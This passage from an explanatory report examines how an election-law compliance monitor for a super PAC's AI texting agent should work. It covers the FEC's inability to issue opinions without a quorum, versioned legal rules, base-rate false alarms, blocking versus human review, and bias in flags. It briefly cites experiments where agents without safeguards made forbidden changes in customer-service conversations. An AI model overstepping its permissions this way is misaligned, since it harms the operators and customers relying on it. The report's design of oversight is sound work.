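Cryptography can reduce what that body learns. Private set intersection lets two organisations find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Simply scrambling phone numbers before sharing them gives little protection, because somebody could scramble every possible number the same way and look for matches.

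A match still wouldn't prove deception. Union members may post the same script on the same evening because their union asked them to, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues acknowledge that genuine grassroots campaigns can look coordinated. They also warn that governments could misuse detection rules against platforms they dislike, and that real-name requirements would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They suggest, as one alternative, letting people verify that they are human while posting anonymously.

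Another weakness of a pool of campaign logs is that groups running fake citizens would be unlikely to join it. The pool would mostly collect conversations between voters and organisations that were trying to obey the law. AI companies and social networks can detect suspicious accounts without the operator's cooperation. Sharing narrow lists of those accounts would probably catch more deception and expose fewer voters.

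## Unclear cases, changing law and the cost of errors

Referring a doubtful message to a lawyer helps only if the lawyer can find the answer. Lakeshore Votes' lawyer still can't be sure whether the super PAC's mass texts are public communications, which affects how the disclaimer and coordination rules apply. Normally the super PAC could ask the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

### How an unclear rule gets an answer

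The usual way to ask is to request an advisory opinion, the FEC's official answer on how campaign finance law applies to a particular plan. According to the FEC's *The advisory opinion process*, people must ask about their own activity and describe it completely. The FEC turns away general and hypothetical questions, so it would not answer "May AI agents text voters?" Lakeshore Votes would have to explain whom its agent texts, how it picks them and what it writes.

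The FEC generally has 60 days to answer a request for an advisory opinion, or 20 if a federal candidate asks about an activity related to an election less than 60 days away. The shorter deadline doesn't apply to super PACs, so a super PAC that sent a request on September 10, 2026, might not have received an answer until November 9, six days after the election.

Four of the six commissioners must approve an opinion. It then protects anyone who follows it in good faith and whose activity is the same in all material respects as the activity it describes. *The Federal Election Commission's Interpretive Role After Loper Bright* (Dickerson, 2026), by a Republican who served on the commission until 2025, calls opinions "shields, not swords" because they can grant immunity but can't create a new rule to punish people. A programmer can therefore use an opinion to add a case that the monitor allows,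 but not to justify a new ban. The protection lasts only as long as the facts stay the same. If Lakeshore Votes obtained an opinion about texts from approved scripts and later let its agent write freely, it might lose the protection.

Enforcement cases also clarify the rules, as the Zekelman settlement did for foreign executives, but only after somebody has acted. Courts make the final decision on what a statute means, and since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, they no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous one. Another decision that year, *Corner Post*, gave people six years to challenge a regulation from the time it harms them, rather than from the time the agency adopts it. Dickerson points out that new political committees form for every election, so somebody will usually be able to challenge even an old FEC rule.

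The FEC often failed to answer even when it had enough members. In the 2010s its commissioners split on requests about coordination, contribution limits and disclaimers on very short text ads, among other subjects. The regulation that lets small online ads carry a shortened disclaimer took from 2011 to 2022 to complete.

### A commission that can't vote

The FEC has lacked a quorum since the end of April 2025, when Dickerson's resignation left it with three commissioners. Another resigned that October, and the two who remain are both Democrats. Broussard (2026), in *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary*, called this the agency's longest period without a quorum. Staff still publish financial reports, answer routine questions and accept complaints. But the commission can't issue advisory opinions, change regulations, open investigations or impose fines.

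The FEC's backlog of enforcement cases doubled in a year, from 154 to 307, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). The FEC's *Status of Enforcement* (2026) shows that staff had finished reports on 157 of those cases by late July and were waiting for the commissioners to act. Nearly a third of the backlog is close to the five-year statute of limitations, according to Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026).

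In July 2026, two members of Congress, Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer, wrote to the FEC and two government departments asking for help to keep AI chatbots from giving voters false information about the midterms. They wanted the agencies to coordinate and to press AI companies about their safeguards. Broussard replied that month that the FEC "cannot proceed", according to documents CBS News obtained. The letter didn't request an advisory opinion, and it wouldn't have qualified as a request for one because it concerned other people's activities. False voting information is also mostly outside campaign finance law, so even a full commission might have done little more than write to the companies.

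In September 2025 the Coolidge Reagan Foundation formally asked the FEC whether it could give campaigns certain free legal services. The FEC's *AO 2025-08* (2025) lists two extensions of time from the foundation, the latest in February 2026, but no answer.

President Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, that same month. The Senate Rules Committee questioned them on November 17 and approved them along party lines on December 1. They now need a vote of the full Senate, where Republicans have enough seats to confirm them but will lose their majority in January. Nominations still pending then would generally have to be resubmitted. The Block's *Senate panel advances Trump’s SEC nominees Johnson and Levine to full Senate* (2026) makes this point about nominees to another agency.

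Confirmation would give the FEC four members, two from each party, so every important decision would have to be unanimous. The members would also have a backlog to clear. Broussard recalls in Campaigns & Elections' *New FEC Chair* that after a similar gap in 2020, the commission needed a year to clear 60 percent of more than 450 cases.

Lakeshore Votes would be unwise to act as if the law did not apply during this period. In *Federal Election Commission*, a briefing for Congress, Garrett (2025) explains that the rules remain in force and the Justice Department can still prosecute crimes. A restored commission could also pursue an October 2026 violation for up to five years afterward.

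Private lawsuits are another risk. If the FEC doesn't act on a complaint within 120 days, the person who filed it can ask a court to declare that failure unlawful. If the court does, and the FEC doesn't comply within 30 days, that person can sue the alleged violator directly. After a court gave the FEC 30 days to reconsider a dismissed complaint, the FEC (2025) told the court in July 2025 that it had no quorum. A super PAC's opponents may therefore be able to sue it when the FEC can't act. Courts haven't settled how far they may review the FEC's decisions not to enforce the law. A federal appeals court heard arguments on that question in February 2025 but had issued no opinion by July 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Happened to End Citizens United PAC v. FEC?* (2026).

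### Rules with dates

Until the FEC can answer, the super PAC's lawyer has to choose a reading of each unclear rule. The monitor should store that reading separately from the law, with the lawyer's reasons and a review date. The law also changes, sometimes during a campaign.

| Date | Change | What the monitor has to record |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The FEC loses its quorum | Which questions still have no official answer |
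| June 2025 | The Supreme Court limits most federal injunctions to the people who sued | Whom each injunction protects |
| August 2025 | A court strikes down a California deepfake law | That a law still in print is blocked |
| June 2026 | *NRSC v. FEC* ends limits on coordinated party spending | That parties and super PACs now have different rules |
| September 2026 | The Supreme Court temporarily restores a federal notice that lets parties pay candidates' advertising rates | That the permission could end during the lawsuit |
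| Autumn 2026 | Washington State's regulator stops enforcing a limit on candidates' own money | That the limit is still law |

An official website is a good source for the text of a rule, but it isn't enough to establish whether the rule is still in force. The eCFR's *Issuance of advisory opinions* showed that the federal election regulations were up to date as of July 16, 2026, and last amended in February 2025. The regulations therefore couldn't yet reflect the Supreme Court's June ruling on party spending, and the FEC can't repeal a regulation without a quorum. Dickerson recounts an earlier case in which a federal court ordered an FEC regulation struck from the code, but the regulation stayed in print for five years.

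A versioned rule keeps each text together with the period and circumstances in which it applies. A record could look like this:

```
rule_version:
  text, source and lawyer's reading
  place and elections covered
  date it took effect
  dates of the acts it covers
  date the super PAC learned of it
  status: in force, blocked or not enforced
  if blocked: whom the order protects, and from whom
  date to check again
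```

The date a law takes effect can differ from the dates of the acts it covers. In April 2023, New Jersey cut the time its election commission had to fine campaigns from ten years to two, and made the change retroactive. The commission then dismissed 107 pending complaints, according to NJ Spotlight News' *Remade ELEC board meets for the first time* (2023). The date the super PAC learned of a change also belongs in the record, because it helps explain why the monitor allowed an ad that a court had made illegal that morning.

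A law that is in force but not enforced also needs its own status. Washington State bars candidates for the legislature from putting more than $75,000 of their own money into their campaigns in the last 21 days before a general election. According to the law firm Nossaman's *Compliance Notes* (2026), the state's regulator told its staff not to enforce the limit because it might be unconstitutional, but the law itself hasn't changed. If a candidate tells an agent to transfer $80,000 in that period, the monitor should refer the payment to a lawyer, because the regulator could change its mind and the candidate may not want to take that risk.

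Injunctions further complicate the record. In *Trump v. CASA*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to block a government policy for everyone, and should generally protect only the people who sued. Suppose a judge bars Minnesota's attorney general from enforcing the state's deepfake ban against one satirist. That order doesn't protect Lakeshore Votes, and even the satirist could face charges from a county prosecutor it doesn't cover. Courts have not settled whether the state could prosecute him for videos he posted while the order was in effect if a higher court later reverses it.

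### One advertisement in two states

A television station in Fargo reaches viewers in both North Dakota and Minnesota, and online ads can cross state lines even when the buyer targets one state. The monitor therefore has to consider where people will see an ad as well as which election it concerns.

It is seldom impossible to obey two states' laws at once. More often, one law is stricter than the other. For example, one state may allow a labelled deepfake that its neighbour prohibits. The super PAC can then follow the stricter rule everywhere, which is simple but stops some lawful ads, or make a different version for each state. Separate versions work well for texts, because the voter file contains addresses, but less well for broadcasts. Labelling rules can conflict more directly if each state requires its own wording and a short ad doesn't have room for both.

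Federal law may also displace a state rule in races for Congress or the presidency. In 2012 the FEC advised a polling firm that federal law displaced New Hampshire's disclaimer requirement for telephone surveys that mentioned only federal candidates. A campaign could now ask whether the same reasoning applies to a state's AI labeling requirement, but the FEC can't answer.

### Most alarms can be false

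Even a monitor with up-to-date rules will make mistakes. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000,000 messages and 0.1 percent of them violate a rule. The monitor catches 95 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the lawful messages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Lawful messages | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

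Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are right, or 8.7 percent. The check is fairly accurate, but lawful messages are so much more common that a small share of them outnumbers nearly all the violations. In general, if *v* is the share of messages that violate the rule, *c* the share of violations caught and *f* the share of lawful messages wrongly flagged, then

share of flags that are right = *vc* / (*vc* + (1 − *v*)*f*)

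Catching every violation would raise the share of flags that are correct only slightly, to 9.1 percent. Cutting the false-flag rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to 49 percent. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the check could wrongly flag only about one in 9,500 lawful messages.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how often the agent misbehaves. In Im's customer-service experiments, agents without safeguards made forbidden changes in 19.3 percent of airline conversations but 0.8 percent of retail ones. If a check had the error rates in the example, 96 percent of its airline flags and 43 percent of its retail flags would be correct. A vendor's test on a collection full of violations therefore reveals little about what share of a careful campaign's flags will be false alarms.

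### Blocking, referring and running out of time

If the monitor blocked every flagged message in the example, it would stop more than ten lawful messages for each violation. Blocking them all is worthwhile only if letting one violation through is more than ten times as bad as stopping one lawful message.

Blocking a doubtful message probably makes sense when the risk is a wrong election date. A voter given the wrong date could miss the chance to vote, whereas the agent can check a wrongly blocked reminder against the official record and send it a minute later. Blocking makes much less sense when the question is whether an ad is express advocacy. If the monitor wrongly treats the ad as issue speech, the super PAC may file a report late and pay a fine, but if it blocks the ad, voters may never see lawful criticism of a candidate.

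Referring the messages to people reduces the harm but takes time. At two minutes each, 10,940 messages would take one person about 365 hours, or more than nine working weeks. Grouping messages saves time when the agent sends the same text to thousands of voters, because a lawyer needs to read it only once, but it saves little in conversations, where the agent writes a new reply each time.

Referring a message to the lawyer can also have the same effect as blocking it. Suppose an opponent makes a new accusation on Sunday, November 1, 2026, and the agent drafts a reply, but the lawyer doesn't approve it until Wednesday, the day after the election. The monitor therefore needs a rule for messages that nobody reviews in time. It could release those whose only problem is how to report the spending, because the super PAC can amend a report later. It should keep holding a message that gives an unconfirmed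 polling place, because a later correction would not help a voter who has already gone to the wrong building.

### Is a monitor a private censor?

Courts are especially suspicious of government orders that stop speech before anyone hears it. A speaker punished afterwards has already spoken, and a judge can examine what was said. A monitor acts entirely before a message is sent, and a programmer rather than a judge decides how it treats doubtful cases. Dickerson's criticism of vague campaign laws also applies to monitors. He regards the caution these laws cause as a hidden burden on expression, because nobody sees the sentences that speakers leave out. With a monitor, the lost speech could be even harder to notice if staff see only the messages that pass.

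The main reply is that a principal can still speak when a check blocks its agent. Lakeshore Votes' staff can send the blocked text themselves, publish it on the group's website or say it at a rally. A private group may decide what its own software sends, just as a newspaper may have a lawyer read an article before publishing it.

This is a good answer when the super PAC chooses the rules and can override them. It is weaker when a vendor or AI company imposes the check, particularly if its competitors all do the same. A small campaign that relies on an agent to respond to 10,000 voters can't realistically type those messages by hand, so its freedom to speak without the agent may be of little use in the last week of October. The answer largely fails if a government requires the monitor and dictates what it blocks. Such a requirement would resemble the film licensing that the Supreme Court restricted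 in 1965, when it required censors to go to court promptly and prove that a film was unprotected.

Even a voluntary monitor can make its users too cautious. If a staff member overrides a warning and a court later finds the message illegal, the log may help prove that the violation was knowing. Staff may therefore drop lawful messages that the monitor flags. The monitor should label an uncertain flag "possible problem, not reviewed" rather than "illegal", give its reason and let an authorised person release the message. It should also keep the blocked drafts, so that a lawyer can sample them each week and estimate how much lawful speech the super PAC is losing.

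### Who bears the errors

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 900,000 of the million messages are in English and 100,000 are in Spanish, with the same share of violations in each. The check wrongly flags 0.8 percent of the lawful English messages and 2.8 percent of the lawful Spanish ones. That produces 7,193 false flags in English and 2,797 in Spanish, the same total of 9,990 as before. The overall rate is still 1 percent, but a lawful Spanish message is three and a half times as likely to be held up as a lawful English one.

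A gap like this is plausible, since de la Fuente and colleagues found chatbots' voting answers less reliable in Spanish. The super PAC should measure false flags in each language using messages that fluent speakers have already judged lawful. If the Spanish check wrongly flags more messages, the super PAC can hire more Spanish-speaking reviewers or prepare approved Spanish texts before the last week of the campaign. Loosening the Spanish check until the flag rates match would be a mistake if it let through more messages with false polling places.

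Differences between parties are harder to interpret. Suppose a vendor serves both sides and each sends 500,000 messages. Violations make up 0.05 percent of one side's messages and 0.15 percent of the other's. A check with the original error rates would wrongly flag 1 percent of the lawful messages on both sides. About 4.5 percent of the flags on the first side's messages would be correct, compared with 12.5 percent on the second's. The second side would also get more flags in total, but neither difference would show that the check was biased.

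A better test is to take lawful messages, swap the candidates and parties while keeping the claims equally well supported, and see whether the flags change. If the monitor holds "Whitlock voted to close your clinic" but passes the same sentence about her opponent, whose voting record supports it equally well, the vendor has found an error it can fix.
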